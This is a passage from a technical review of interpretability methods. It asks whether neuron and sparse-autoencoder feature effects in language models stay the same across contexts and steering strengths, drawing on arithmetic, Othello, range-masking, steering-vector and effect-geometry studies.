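Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model uses one arithmetic mechanism in all formats and fails when that mechanism is in the wrong state. The repairs are only moderate evidence of why the model fails, because the copied activations may simply contain the answer. A simple classifier could usually recover the answer from the state of Llama-3-8B by layer 19, and the copied neurons came from layer 16 onwards. Copying activations from a calculation with different operands would help to settle this. If the model then gave the other calculation's answer, the copied activations would be supplying an answer rather than repairing the calculation. Naganna and colleagues describe this control but discuss results only for matching operands and random neurons.

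The same set of activations led to the same answer in a word problem and in a symbolic prompt, so the rest of the network must have used them in much the same way. The effect therefore carried over from one region to another. Part of this agreement is close to automatic, however, because neurons in the last layers write almost directly to the logits, so the context can change their effect very little.

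The selection also favours neurons that affect the answer in all three formats. A neuron that fires in all three but affects the answer in only one would rank highly in only one list, so it would not enter the shared set. Region tests are meant to find this kind of neuron. The high repair rate among the shared neurons is therefore weak evidence about how common non-uniform effects are among arithmetic neurons in general.

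A shared neuron can apparently contribute to the same answer in two formats while responding to partly different features of the operands. Naganna and colleagues assigned heuristic labels to each neuron separately in each format, and on average only 30.6% of the neurons received exactly the same labels in all three (53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication). This overlap is far above chance, which would give 5.2% for addition, and most of the other neurons kept some of their labels.

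### One calculation with different outputs

In the three-format study, the correct answer was always the same token. An effect can also carry over between tasks whose answers are different tokens. In that case, comparing logits is misleading.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and later converts 14 into February. The addition relies on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing the layer's other neurons and keeping these 28 left it at 86%. All but one of the neurons they identified for months, weekdays and hours were among the 28, and the exception was a neuron for hours.

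To confirm that the tasks share an intermediate result, Feucht and colleagues copied the part of the model's internal state that represents the sum from one prompt to another. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying in the other direction made the model output 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month.

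Suppose a researcher ablates one of these neurons in two regions, ordinary sums and questions about months. In a sum that comes to 14, the logit of "14" falls, and in the question about August, the logit of "February" falls. The two vectors of logit changes have almost no tokens in common, so their cosine could be close to zero even though the neuron contributes to the same addition in both regions. Measuring the change in the model's representation of the sum, just after layer 18, would show the agreement. A difference in logits therefore means that the effects diverge somewhere between the feature and the output, and an intermediate readout helps to show where.

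In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single models on two versions of Othello at once. In one variant, flanked discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a move is legal if it touches one of the player's own discs. They found the directions that represent the board in each version and used them to change the model's record of a square. Directions from standard Othello worked nearly as well in the variant as the variant's own, although the two sets had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67.

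Changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" makes different moves legal under the two sets of rules. Even if the edit has the same effect on the model's record of the board in both games, it should therefore raise the logits of different squares. Chawla and colleagues also found a mechanism in the middle layers that represents which game is being played, and steering it changed which rules the model applied to an ambiguous sequence of moves.

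These edits changed the state in all eight layers at five times the basic strength, which Chawla and colleagues note may be more than necessary. Strong edits can hide differences that smaller ones would reveal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the two games share a representation of the board, but weaker evidence that small changes to that representation have equally uniform effects.

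### Turning the experiments into region tests

The pattern ablations in Othello and the heuristic ablations in arithmetic mainly compare inputs where the ablated neurons are active with inputs where most of them are inactive. A strict region test compares the effect of a single feature in two regions where it is active. Results from ablating groups of neurons can't replace this test, because a different mix of neurons may be active in each region.

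Suppose an ablated group contains two neurons with uniform effects. Removing neuron X lowers a square's logit by 1.2 wherever X fires, and removing neuron Y lowers it by 0.7 wherever Y fires. X fires only in target positions, while Y fires in both target and control positions. Ablating the pair lowers the logit by 1.9 in target positions and 0.7 in control positions. These values are close to the averages in the 48-square Othello test, although neither neuron's effect depends on the region.

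For Othello, a researcher could start from a neuron whose decision tree has two "on" paths. Region A would contain positions that satisfy only the first path's conditions, and region B positions that satisfy only the second's. The positions should come from games not used to train the tree, and the researcher would keep only those in which the neuron is actually active. They would match the regions on activation, move number and number of legal moves, then set the neuron to zero and record the logits of all 60 squares.

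If both paths describe ways of making the same square legal, the ablation will probably show a uniform effect with two triggers. If they concern different squares, the ablation may lower one square's logit in A and another's in B, which would make the neuron a candidate composite feature. The test is more likely to find a difference for neurons in layers before layer 7, the last in OthelloGPT. Only the final normalisation follows layer 7, so a neuron there will have nearly the same direction of effect in any two regions.

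Neuron 1463 in layer 17 of Llama3-8B is a suitable candidate from the arithmetic study. Nikankin and colleagues list it under two heuristics for addition, one for prompts whose first operand leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5, and one for prompts whose second operand does. The two regions can consist of mirrored prompts. "42 + 13 =" belongs to region A because 42 leaves remainder 2, and "13 + 42 =" belongs to region B. Both prompts have the same operands and answer, which removes two common reasons for the logits to differ.

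The researcher would exclude sums in which both operands leave remainder 2, check that the neuron fires on both sums in each pair, and ablate it alone at the "=" token. They would then subtract one sum's logit changes from the other's. They should measure logits because ablating a single neuron will rarely change the top answer. The fourteen layers after this neuron could use its output differently depending on which operand triggered it.

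The three-format study needs the fewest changes because the same operands already appear in symbols, code and words. A researcher could ablate one neuron at a time at the final token and compare the effects on the same calculation in each format. Neurons whose heuristic labels change between formats would be a sensible starting point, and it would also be sensible to include neurons that are active in all three formats but important in only one.

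A neuron's activation in a Llama model can be strongly negative because it is the product of two readings of the state, only one of which passes through a function like ReLU. Feucht and colleagues describe two neurons with nearly identical write directions, one that fires for odd sums and one for even sums. The second always has a negative activation, so it pushes the state in the opposite direction from the first. If a single neuron had an activation of +2 in one region and −2 in another, ablating it would change the state in opposite directions in the two regions. This could reverse the sign of the effect even if later layers treated both regions the same way. Researchers should therefore include strongly negative activations in the active set and compare positive and negative cases separately.

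## Activation strength and steering strength

Ablation removes more where a feature fires more strongly, so its effects may differ between two regions for that reason alone. But a feature may also respond weakly to one kind of input and strongly to another, which makes activation strength a natural way to define regions. Researchers can therefore define regions by activation strength, or hold it constant when they define regions by something else.

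### Assigning concepts to ranges of activation

Oikarinen and Weng found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that a neuron's highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. The inputs that activate a neuron more weakly are often very different from those that activate it most strongly.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, assign each concept its own range of a neuron's activation. Their method, NeuronLens, treats each entry of the model's internal state as a neuron, so these are not MLP neurons. For each concept, they record the neuron's activation on labelled examples and calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. The concept's range is

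μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

which contains about 98.8% of the concept's activations if they follow a bell curve. To erase a concept, they pick the neurons with the largest average activation on it, ignoring sign, and set each one to zero only when its activation falls inside the range. They compare this range masking with zeroing the same neurons on every input.

One of their tasks, DBPedia-14, is to sort short articles into 14 classes, such as companies. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for it and masked half of the neurons in one late layer. They prompted Llama-3.2-3B with a few examples of the task and masked 30% of its neurons. They also measured Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token.

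| DBPedia-14 | Whole neurons | Ranges only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, change in accuracy on the target class | −0.810 | −0.782 |
| GPT-2, change in accuracy on other classes | −0.154 | −0.015 |
| Llama, change in accuracy on the target class | −0.992 | −0.986 |
| Llama, change in accuracy on other classes | −0.912 | −0.663 |
| Llama, perplexity (7.0 before masking) | 12.2 | 7.9 |

Range masking erased the target class almost as thoroughly as masking whole neurons, with less damage elsewhere. In GPT-2 the other classes were nearly unaffected, but in Llama they still lost two thirds of their accuracy.

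In an appendix, Haider and colleagues apply the same method to SAE features of Gemma-2-2B. With an SAE of about 65,000 features, they masked 59 features per class. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 0.175 when they masked the features completely and by 0.098 when they masked them only within the ranges. The model's confidence in the target class fell by almost the same amount either way (0.236 and 0.235), but perplexity rose by 6.2 with complete masking and by only 0.3 with range masking. With a smaller SAE, the accuracy losses on other classes were closer, at 0.169 and 0.140. A range built on a bell curve suits SAE features less well, because their activations are never negative and are usually zero.

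### Specificity or a smaller edit

Range masking may do less damage to other classes than ablating the whole neuron because each range represents one concept, or only because it changes fewer activations. On inputs from the target class, both methods zero almost the same activations, so they should do similar damage. On other inputs, range masking leaves some activations unchanged, so it would do less damage even if a neuron had the same effect per unit of activation in every class.

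Range masking leaves more of the other class's activations unchanged when the classes are farther apart. If two classes have equally wide bell curves with means 1σ apart, 93% of the other class's activations fall inside the target's range. This falls to 69% at 2σ, 31% at 3σ and 7% at 4σ. On DBPedia-14, two thirds of the pairs of class distributions in GPT-2 overlapped by less than 25%, compared with about a quarter in Llama. The smaller overlap could explain why range masking helped more in GPT-2, but it fits both explanations.

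None of the experiments by Haider and colleagues controls for the amount of zeroing. A researcher could add this control by counting how many of the selected neurons range masking leaves alone on each input from another class, and then sparing the same number at random. If the other classes did equally well with random sparing, the smaller edit would explain the benefit of range masking. Ideally the control would also match the total size of the zeroed activations.

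Another of their experiments suggests that the size of the edit matters a great deal. They scaled Llama's selected neurons down by a constant factor instead of zeroing them. In four of the 14 classes, this lowered accuracy on the target class by more than 95 percentage points. Across those four, accuracy fell by an average of 97 points on the target class and 28 on the other classes. Zeroing only within the ranges lowered accuracy by 98 points on the same targets and 67 on the other classes, so the gentler edit was much more selective even though it used no ranges. But scaling raised perplexity by about 3, compared with 0.9 for zeroing within the ranges, presumably because fewer activations on ordinary text fall inside the ranges.

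However, a smaller edit can do more harm. Haider and colleagues also compared the two kinds of masking in each layer of GPT-2 on a task of recognising six emotions. In layer 10 of 12, range masking lowered scores on the other emotions by 23 points on average, compared with 14 for whole-neuron masking, although range masking changed fewer activations. One possible reason is that whole-neuron masking zeroes the same neurons on every input, while range masking zeroes a different set depending on the input and may create combinations of activations that later layers process badly.

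The result also depends on what is measured. When GPT-2 sorted news articles into four topics, range masking reduced accuracy on the other topics less than whole-neuron masking did (by 0.063 versus 0.155), but reduced the model's confidence in the right answer more (by 0.223 versus 0.163).

These results show that ranges can help erase a concept, but they are weak evidence that a neuron does different things at different activation strengths. To test that, a researcher would have to edit one neuron by the same amount on inputs from two ranges and compare the effects.

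### Holding strength constant

Matching the regions on activation is one way to hold strength constant. In a hypothetical example with 100 inputs per region, ablating a feature lowers a logit by 1 where the feature fires weakly, by 3 where it fires moderately and by 6 where it fires strongly, in every kind of text.

| Activation | Effect of ablation | Inputs in region A | Inputs in region B |
|---|---|---|---|
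| Weak | −1 | 10 | 60 |
| Moderate | −3 | 30 | 30 |
| Strong | −6 | 60 | 10 |
| **Average effect** | | **−4.6** | **−2.1** |

The averages differ only because the feature fires more strongly in region A. If the researcher randomly keeps 10 weak, 30 moderate and 10 strong inputs from each region, both averages become −3.2.

Matching discards half the data in this example. The bands also have to be narrow, or the inputs from A will tend to have higher activations within each band than those from B. The matched inputs may also be untypical of their region. Haider and colleagues describe a neuron they associate with science and technology news. Articles near the middle of its range were about computer chips, while those near the top edge were about Wi-Fi pricing plans and a phone company's shares, which are close to business news. Matching science and business articles on this neuron's activation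 would disproportionately select borderline articles like these, and could make the two regions look more alike than they usually are.

Clamping avoids this by keeping every input and setting the feature to one value in both regions. Since clamping can raise the activation in one region and lower it in the other, the researcher should compare two clamped runs with each other, not a clamped run with the unmodified model. The difference between clamping to 0 and clamping to 4 is exactly 4 units of the write direction on every input. Let F(x, v) be a logit on input x with the feature clamped to v. The effect of strength v in region R is then

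D_R(v) = average over x in R of [F(x, v) − F(x, 0)]

The feature's original activation no longer affects the size of the edit. This comparison also works when the regions are defined by activation strength, where inputs can't be matched on strength across regions. If inputs from a weak band and a strong band give the same D_R(v), the bands differed only in how much ablation removed. If D_R(v) differs, something else about the inputs changes the feature's effect.

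The chosen value should be one the feature reaches naturally in both regions, because strong clamping can completely hide a difference between them, as it did in the worked example with two later units. Calculating D_R(v) at several values and comparing the dose-response curves is safer. If the curves coincide, the feature has the same effect at every strength tested, even if its usual strength differs between regions.

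A quicker option is to divide each region's effect by its activation. This is valid only if the effect is proportional to the amount removed, up to the strengths that occur naturally. Suppose a later unit responds only to the amount by which the feature's activation exceeds 2. An activation of 3 then has an effect of 1, and an activation of 6 has an effect of 4, so the effect per unit of activation is 0.33 in one case and 0.67 in the other. Two regions with these activations would seem to differ even though both follow the same dose-response curve.

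A researcher can check for proportionality by removing half of each activation and seeing whether the effect also halves. Small edits are more likely to have proportional effects. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a small exploratory project on neurons in Gemma-2-2B, used slopes to predict the effects of interventions. The predictions worked well for choosing candidate neurons but overestimated the effects of larger changes, because of normalisation and interactions in later layers.

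Even where the effect is proportional to activation, dividing the average effect by the average activation is better than computing a ratio for each input and averaging the ratios. An input with an activation of 0.1 and a logit change of −0.5 has a ratio of −5 per unit, so a few weak activations can dominate the average of the ratios.

### One feature at many steering strengths

Steering changes the activation by the same amount in every region, but the starting activations still differ. Steering by 2 units raises the activation from 6 to 8 in one region and from 2 to 4 in another, and the model may respond differently in those two ranges.

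In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined how much a feature's effect can change with steering strength. One SAE feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because the contexts that activated it most strongly included statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered with it at five strengths, asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and sampled 12 answers to each.

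| Steering coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers that a standard check flags as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Answers without heavy repetition | 29.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 12.5% | 0% |

At a steering coefficient of +500, the model largely replaced disclaimers with a contemplative voice ("I ponder on the nature of thought"), and introspective vocabulary rose from 0.6 to 15.2 words per hundred. If the feature simply promoted disclaimers, they would have become more frequent as the coefficient rose. Most of the answers at +500 soon began repeating whole phrases, which the standard check missed because it looks only for very short answers and for words or characters repeated back to back.

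The result was cleaner for a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B. At a steering strength of −200, the share of answers in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%, and the text was about as varied as normal. The share of answers with disclaimers fell only from 97.2% to 61.1%, so most answers contained both the "we" voice and a disclaimer.

Two other Qwen features show why the text needs to be checked for breakdown when a behaviour becomes less common. With the first, the share of answers using philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at −1000 to 98.6% at +500, and the text mostly stayed intact. With the second, the share rose to 51.4% and then fell to 1.4% at +1000, but 88.9% of the answers at +1000 were broken, so the fall reflects the breakdown of the text rather than a second behaviour.

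Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tried measuring how surprising the steered text was, given the unsteered model's predictions. The contemplative answers were 6.8 times as surprising as normal ones, while strings of disconnected words from another feature were only 1.3 times as surprising. A limit on surprise would have rejected the contemplative answers, which were a change of voice, and accepted the disconnected words. Measuring how varied the vocabulary is, or reading the answers, works better.

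Their control with random directions, described earlier, concerned a separate finding, so the contemplative voice would need its own control. When they steered against three features at once, 4 of 12 tomato soup recipes had invented codes in place of ingredients or instructions. With 50 random directions that distorted the internal state about as much, this happened in 2 of 400 recipes. The random directions still reduced the variety of the text to 65% of normal.

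It is unclear how many features change their behaviour in this way. A rule fixed in advance flagged one of 50 Qwen features, but the answers for that feature were broken text. The rule also missed the disclaimer feature. At the steering strengths that changed Qwen's style, the model was already repeating itself, so the search had little chance of finding clean cases.

A coefficient of +500 is probably also far above the disclaimer feature's natural strength. Across the whole SAE, no feature's average activation was more than about 32 higher in introspective answers than in practical ones. The coefficient and the activations are comparable only if the write directions have a length near 1, but the gap between 500 and 32 is large. The experiment is better evidence about what the direction can make the model do than about what the feature normally does.

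A rise and fall in a token's probability doesn't require a change in mechanism either. For example, three tokens, X, Y and Z, might have starting logits of 0, −3 and 0, with each unit of steering raising X's logit by 1 and Y's by 2 and leaving Z's unchanged. The probability of X would then be 0.49 without steering, 0.67 at a strength of 2 and 0.12 at a strength of 5. X's logit rises steadily, but Y's overtakes it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a mathematical analysis of steering in a fixed context, describes a similar pattern in which off-target tokens start to lose probability while target tokens are still gaining it.

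Two regions can appear to respond in opposite ways because they start at different points on the same curve. If the logit of Y starts at −3 in region A and at +1 in region B, steering by 2 raises the logit of X by 2 in both regions, but the probability of X rises from 0.49 to 0.67 in A and falls from 0.21 to 0.05 in B.

### Steering that reverses between inputs

Earlier work had found that the effect of steering differs greatly between inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, studied 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. They built each steering vector by averaging the difference between the model's states on answers that matched the behaviour and answers that didn't, rather than using the write direction of a single feature. They then steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured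 the logit of the matching answer minus that of the other answer. The slope of a line fitted to the seven results shows how well steering works.

The slope was positive on average for many behaviours but varied widely between inputs. In several datasets, it was negative for almost half of the inputs, so steering pushed the model away from the intended answer on those inputs. Some datasets had two clusters of inputs with different slopes, as one would expect if a hidden condition divided the inputs into regions.

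Part of the variation came from the answer format. In some datasets, steering worked better when the matching answer was A, and in others when it was B. Whether the answer was "Yes" or "No" also made a difference. Tan and colleagues had balanced these options when building the vectors, but the bias remained.

Format alone can produce reversals. Suppose each unit of steering raises the logit of B relative to A by 1.0 and also favours the matching answer by 0.4. If we measure the matching answer's logit minus the other's, the slope is 1.4 when B matches and −0.6 when A matches, so half the inputs appear to reverse. If we measure B minus A instead, the slopes are 1.4 and 0.6, which shows that steering pushes both groups towards B. Format explained much of the variation in some of the real datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

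Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They built steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt. All seven had a positive average effect, but steering moved about a third of the inputs the wrong way, from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. A logit change of −0.01 counts the same as one of −3 in these percentages, so a region test should also report the sizes of the reversals.

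Reversals were rarer when the individual differences averaged to make a vector pointed in similar directions. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. This explanation applies less directly to a neuron or an SAE feature, whose write direction is not an average over examples of a behaviour, so the rate of one in three can't be used as an estimate for single features.

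### A grid of regions and strengths

A region-by-strength grid combines these checks for one feature. Each row is a region, and each column is a value the researcher clamps the feature to. The values should cover the feature's natural activations in both regions, with perhaps one stronger value to show where the model starts to break down. For comparison, the researcher ablates the feature and adds random directions of the same length as each clamped contribution. The researcher also has the model continue the text with the feature clamped to check that its output stays coherent.

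The first four rows of the invented grid below give the change in one logit compared with clamping the feature to 0. The feature's activation is usually between 1 and 5 in both regions, but averages 2 in region A and 4 in region B.

| Feature clamped to | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature, region A | +1.0 | +2.0 | +3.8 | +5.0 |
| Feature, region B | 0.0 | +0.1 | +1.9 | +4.6 |
| Random directions, region A (average size) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
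| Random directions, region B (average size) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Coherent text, region A | 97% | 97% | 95% | 60% |
| Coherent text, region B | 97% | 96% | 95% | 55% |

If most inputs are close to their region's average activation, ordinary ablation lowers the logit by about 2.0 in A and 1.9 in B. These effects are similar only because the feature fires more strongly in B, which makes up for a weaker response at each activation strength. At a clamp of 2, a value that occurs naturally in both regions, the feature has a clear effect in A and almost none in B. The random directions have equally small effects in both regions, so B isn't less sensitive to edits in general.

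The shape of the curves suggests why the regions differ. Region B at a clamp of 4 resembles region A at 2, as if B's curve had moved two units to the right. This shift would occur if a later unit started further below its threshold in B. If B's effect were instead half of A's at every strength, the later layers might just be passing on a weaker signal, and the random directions would show whether they weaken every edit. At a clamp of 8, the regions look similar again, but so much of the text is incoherent that these results provide little evidence about normal behaviour.

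A change of sign between regions is the strongest evidence against a uniform effect when it occurs at strengths the feature naturally reaches and the text stays coherent. If the sign differs only at strengths the feature never reaches, the intervention may have pushed the model into an unnatural state. If the natural activations in the two regions hardly overlap, the grid has no column with a strength natural to both, so it can't show whether the regions would differ at such a strength.

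The same coefficient can also disturb the model more in regions where the model's internal state vector is shorter. In the Qwen model that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied, the vector's average length was about 1,577 on prompt tokens and 840 on answer tokens, so a coefficient of 500 is 32% of the first and 60% of the second. *Leverage is not reach* (2026) therefore measures the steering of single neurons relative to the vector's length, and uses this scale to predict the strength at which the output will collapse. For 11 of 15 new neurons, it correctly predicted whether any strength would change the behaviour before the collapse, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 10. Measuring coherence in each region is safer than relying on a predicted limit.

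Each prompt appears in every column, so a permutation test should move each prompt's whole curve between regions. The test also needs a single summary statistic chosen in advance, such as the average gap between the curves at natural strengths.

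## Whether a feature's effects point the same way across contexts

A region-by-strength grid requires the researcher to choose the regions before looking at any effects. Hoang and colleagues start from the effects instead. In their method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), they ablate one SAE feature in up to 64 contexts and check whether the resulting logit changes all point in one direction, fall into a few groups, or scatter.

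### From logit changes to cosines

Each context is a text with one token position, and it yields one vector of logit changes Δ, measured against the SAE's reconstruction. Gemma-2-2B has about 256,000 logits, so storing every Δ would take a lot of space. Hoang and colleagues store the change δ in the much shorter vector that the model multiplies by its output matrix W to get the logits. Since Δ = Wδ, the product of two effects is

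Δᵢ · Δₖ = δᵢᵀ (WᵀW) δₖ

and they need to calculate WᵀW only once. The resulting lengths and cosines are the same as for the full vectors. They use the logits before Gemma's soft cap, a final function that compresses large values. In a small check, applying the cap changed some logit differences by as much as 1.44.

They then divide each effect by its length:

vᵢ = Δᵢ / ‖Δᵢ‖

This keeps the direction of each effect and discards its size, so a context where the feature barely matters counts as much as one where it matters a lot. To account for size, they divide the standard deviation of the effects' lengths by the average length and flag the feature if the ratio exceeds 1. In one of their illustrations, four effects point the same way, but the feature's effect is not uniform because their lengths are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 10.

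The cosines between all pairs of normalised effects form a square matrix K, with entries

Kᵢₖ = vᵢ · vₖ

All the tests for a single direction, an axis or a low-dimensional space use this matrix. Hoang and colleagues don't subtract the average change across the vocabulary first, so a shift shared by all logits can distort the cosines.

### The score for a single direction

The score for a single direction is the average of all the entries of K outside the diagonal. The diagonal is left out because every effect has a cosine of 1 with itself. For n contexts,

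C = (sum of Kᵢₖ over all i ≠ k) / (n(n − 1))

Take four effects on two logits, (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (0, −2) and (0, −4). The first two could come from region A of the small network in the earlier worked example, and the other two from region B. After normalisation they become (−1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, −1), and K is

| | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
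| v₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| v₄ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Four of the twelve entries outside the diagonal are 1 and the rest are 0, so C = 4/12 = 0.33.

There is a quicker way to calculate C. If S is the sum of the normalised effects, then ‖S‖² equals the sum of all the entries of K, including the n ones on the diagonal. So

C = (‖S‖² − n) / (n(n − 1))

Here S = (−2, −2) and ‖S‖² = 8, so C is again (8 − 4)/12 ≈ 0.33. With more contexts split equally between two perpendicular directions, C approaches 0.5 from below. Hoang and colleagues require a C of at least 0.80 for a single direction, which they call a directed ray. A cosine of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees.

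Different arrangements of the effects can give a low score. C would be −0.33 if the second pair of effects pointed in the opposite direction from the first, and 0 if all four were perpendicular to one another. The further tests distinguish these cases by measuring how well a line or a plane fits the effects. The fit of a line is the average squared cosine between the effects and the line that maximizes this average.

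| Four normalised effects | C | Fit of best line | Fit of best plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one direction | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Two in one direction, two opposite | −0.33 | 100% | 100% |
| Two in one direction, two perpendicular to them | 0.33 | 50% | 100% |
| All perpendicular to one another | 0 | 25% | 50% |

### One axis with two signs

A feature's effects form an axis if they lie along one line but point in both directions. Such a feature supports certain tokens in some contexts and suppresses the same tokens in others. An SAE feature's activation is never negative, so the later layers must cause the reversal.

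Hoang and colleagues find the line by calculating the eigenvalues of K, which measure how much of the cloud lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They calculate the fit of the best line by dividing the largest eigenvalue by the sum of all of them. They label the feature an axis if this fit is at least 80%, the score C is too low for a single direction, and at least 15% of the effects point each way.

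### Several distinct directions

The third pattern in the table, where the effects point in two directions that don't lie on one line, is closest to what a researcher would expect from a composite feature. Hoang and colleagues fit a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions to detect it.

A normalised effect is an arrow of length 1, so its tip lies on a sphere. A von Mises–Fisher distribution describes a round cluster of tips on that sphere, much as a bell curve describes a cluster of numbers on a line. It has a central direction μ and a concentration κ, and its density at v is proportional to

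exp(κ μ · v)

The tips spread evenly over the sphere when κ is 0 and gather more tightly around μ as κ grows. A mixture combines several clusters, each weighted by its share of the effects.

*Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions* (Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues, 2005) shows how to fit mixtures of these distributions in many dimensions, and uses them to group documents and gene measurements. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first calculates the probability that each point belongs to each cluster, given the current centres and concentrations. It then moves each centre to the average direction of the points, weighted by these probabilities, and updates each cluster's concentration and mixture weight, so a point between two clusters counts partly towards both.

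Hoang and colleagues fit one, two, three and four clusters to each feature's effects. More clusters always fit at least as well, so they choose the number with the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts a penalty for every added parameter. They accept a mixture only if it also meets these conditions:

- Every cluster has at least 10% of the total weight.
- The score C within every cluster is at least 0.70.
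- The weighted average of the scores within clusters exceeds the score for the whole cloud by at least 0.10.
- The assignment of contexts to clusters stays nearly the same when they refit the mixture on eight subsets, each with about 80% of the contexts.

In the worked example, each pair of effects has a score of 1 and the whole cloud has a score of 0.33, so the improvement is 0.67. (With only four contexts, Hoang and colleagues wouldn't label the feature at all.)

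These conditions are strict. A mixture with two large, clearly separate clusters fails them if the criterion selects a third cluster containing only a few stray contexts. A feature may therefore have distinct regimes even if its mixture fails.

### A low-dimensional space, or no structure

Effects can also vary without forming clusters. If a feature lowers the logits of "France" and "French" in proportions that change smoothly across contexts, its effects fill part of a plane. Hoang and colleagues test spaces of two, three, four and eight dimensions, and choose the smallest that accounts for at least 90% of the cloud of effects.

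They add further conditions because 90% alone can mislead. If the first three directions account for 91%, 8% and 1% of the cloud, a plane covers 99% of it, but nearly all of that lies along one line. Shares of 50%, 45%, 3% and 2% describe a real plane, because the second direction matters and the third hardly does. With shares of 35%, 30%, 25% and 10%, the third direction matters almost as much as the second, so there is no clear reason to stop at two.

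A related test is for features whose effects have a reliable average direction and a smaller, systematic variation around it. Hoang and colleagues normalise the effects, subtract their average from each, and check whether two to four dimensions account for at least 80% of the remaining variation. A feature that lowers "France" in every prompt, and also lowers either "French" or "Paris" depending on the prompt, could show this pattern.

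Most features that fail all these tests receive one of two labels. "Unresolved high-dimensional or diffuse" requires positive evidence that the effects spread over many directions. "Undefined geometry" means no pattern fits, including the diffuse one. Some undefined features may have narrowly missed a threshold, so counting them all as diffuse would be wrong.

### Value-like and pointer-like features

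Hoang and colleagues expected the pattern to depend on a feature's role, which they describe using two terms from programming. A value-like feature carries fairly fixed information. For example, a feature for Paris might have similar effects in a question about the capital of France and in a comparison of tourist destinations. A pointer-like feature, such as the copying features described earlier, helps perform an operation on whatever the context provides.

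Hoang and colleagues looked for pointer-like features in four tasks. Two were the copying and label-recall tasks described earlier. In the third, PrOntoQA, the prompt contains rules about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model has to apply them to a new name. In the fourth, the prompt gives a few translated words and the model has to translate another. They treat translation as a mixed case because the prompt specifies the task but the answer comes from what the model learned in training.

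For each task they built 1,000 prompt families, each with its own template, demonstrations or word assignments, and kept 50 correctly answered examples per family. They selected a feature if it fired at the last token in at least 90% of all examples and if, in at least 90% of the families, it did so in at least 90% of the family's examples. This excludes features that respond to one particular word. Between 4 and 78 features qualified, depending on the task and the SAE. Removing each set of features at once reduced accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, always more than removing matched random features did. This doesn't show that every feature in a set matters.

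The value-like features came from a task about cities, in which the model completes sentences such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of". The researcher copies feature activations from a sentence about Tokyo to try to make the model answer "Japan" without changing its other answers about Paris. A learned mask selects which features to copy. It has a switch for each feature, and training gradually pushes each switch towards fully on or fully off.

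In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) used such masks to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse. SAE features generally did not do this as well as ordinary neurons. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) added the procedure to a standard set of SAE tests. They trained the mask on 7,000 examples, half to reward the intended change and half to penalise side effects.

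The mask is a loose way to find features about countries. In one of the three SAEs that Hoang and colleagues studied, it selected 12,900 features, about a fifth of the dictionary. These can hardly all encode countries, and "value-like" here means only that a feature helped with the edit. It is also unclear how much the selection would change if repeated. Chanin (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026) ran the test five times on another SAE from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The combined score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of only 0.001, but different runs could reach the same score with different features.

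### Results on Gemma-2-2B

All three SAEs read the state after layer 12, and each has about 65,000 features. The first, which Hoang and colleagues call ReLU, has the basic design. The second, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. The third, Matryoshka Batch TopK, applies a similar limit across a batch of tokens and nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

The table adds up the results for the three SAEs and leaves out 8,750 value-like features (45% of those selected) that had fewer than eight usable contexts.

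| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 3 (1.3%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| One axis, two signs | 0 | 14 (0.1%) |
| Several distinct directions | 0 | 12 (0.1%) |
| Two-dimensional space | 0 | 27 (0.3%) |
| Space of three, four or eight dimensions | 3 (1.3%) | 1,390 (13.1%) |
| Low-dimensional variation around an average | 0 | 607 (5.7%) |
| Roughly one-dimensional | 0 | 8 (0.1%) |
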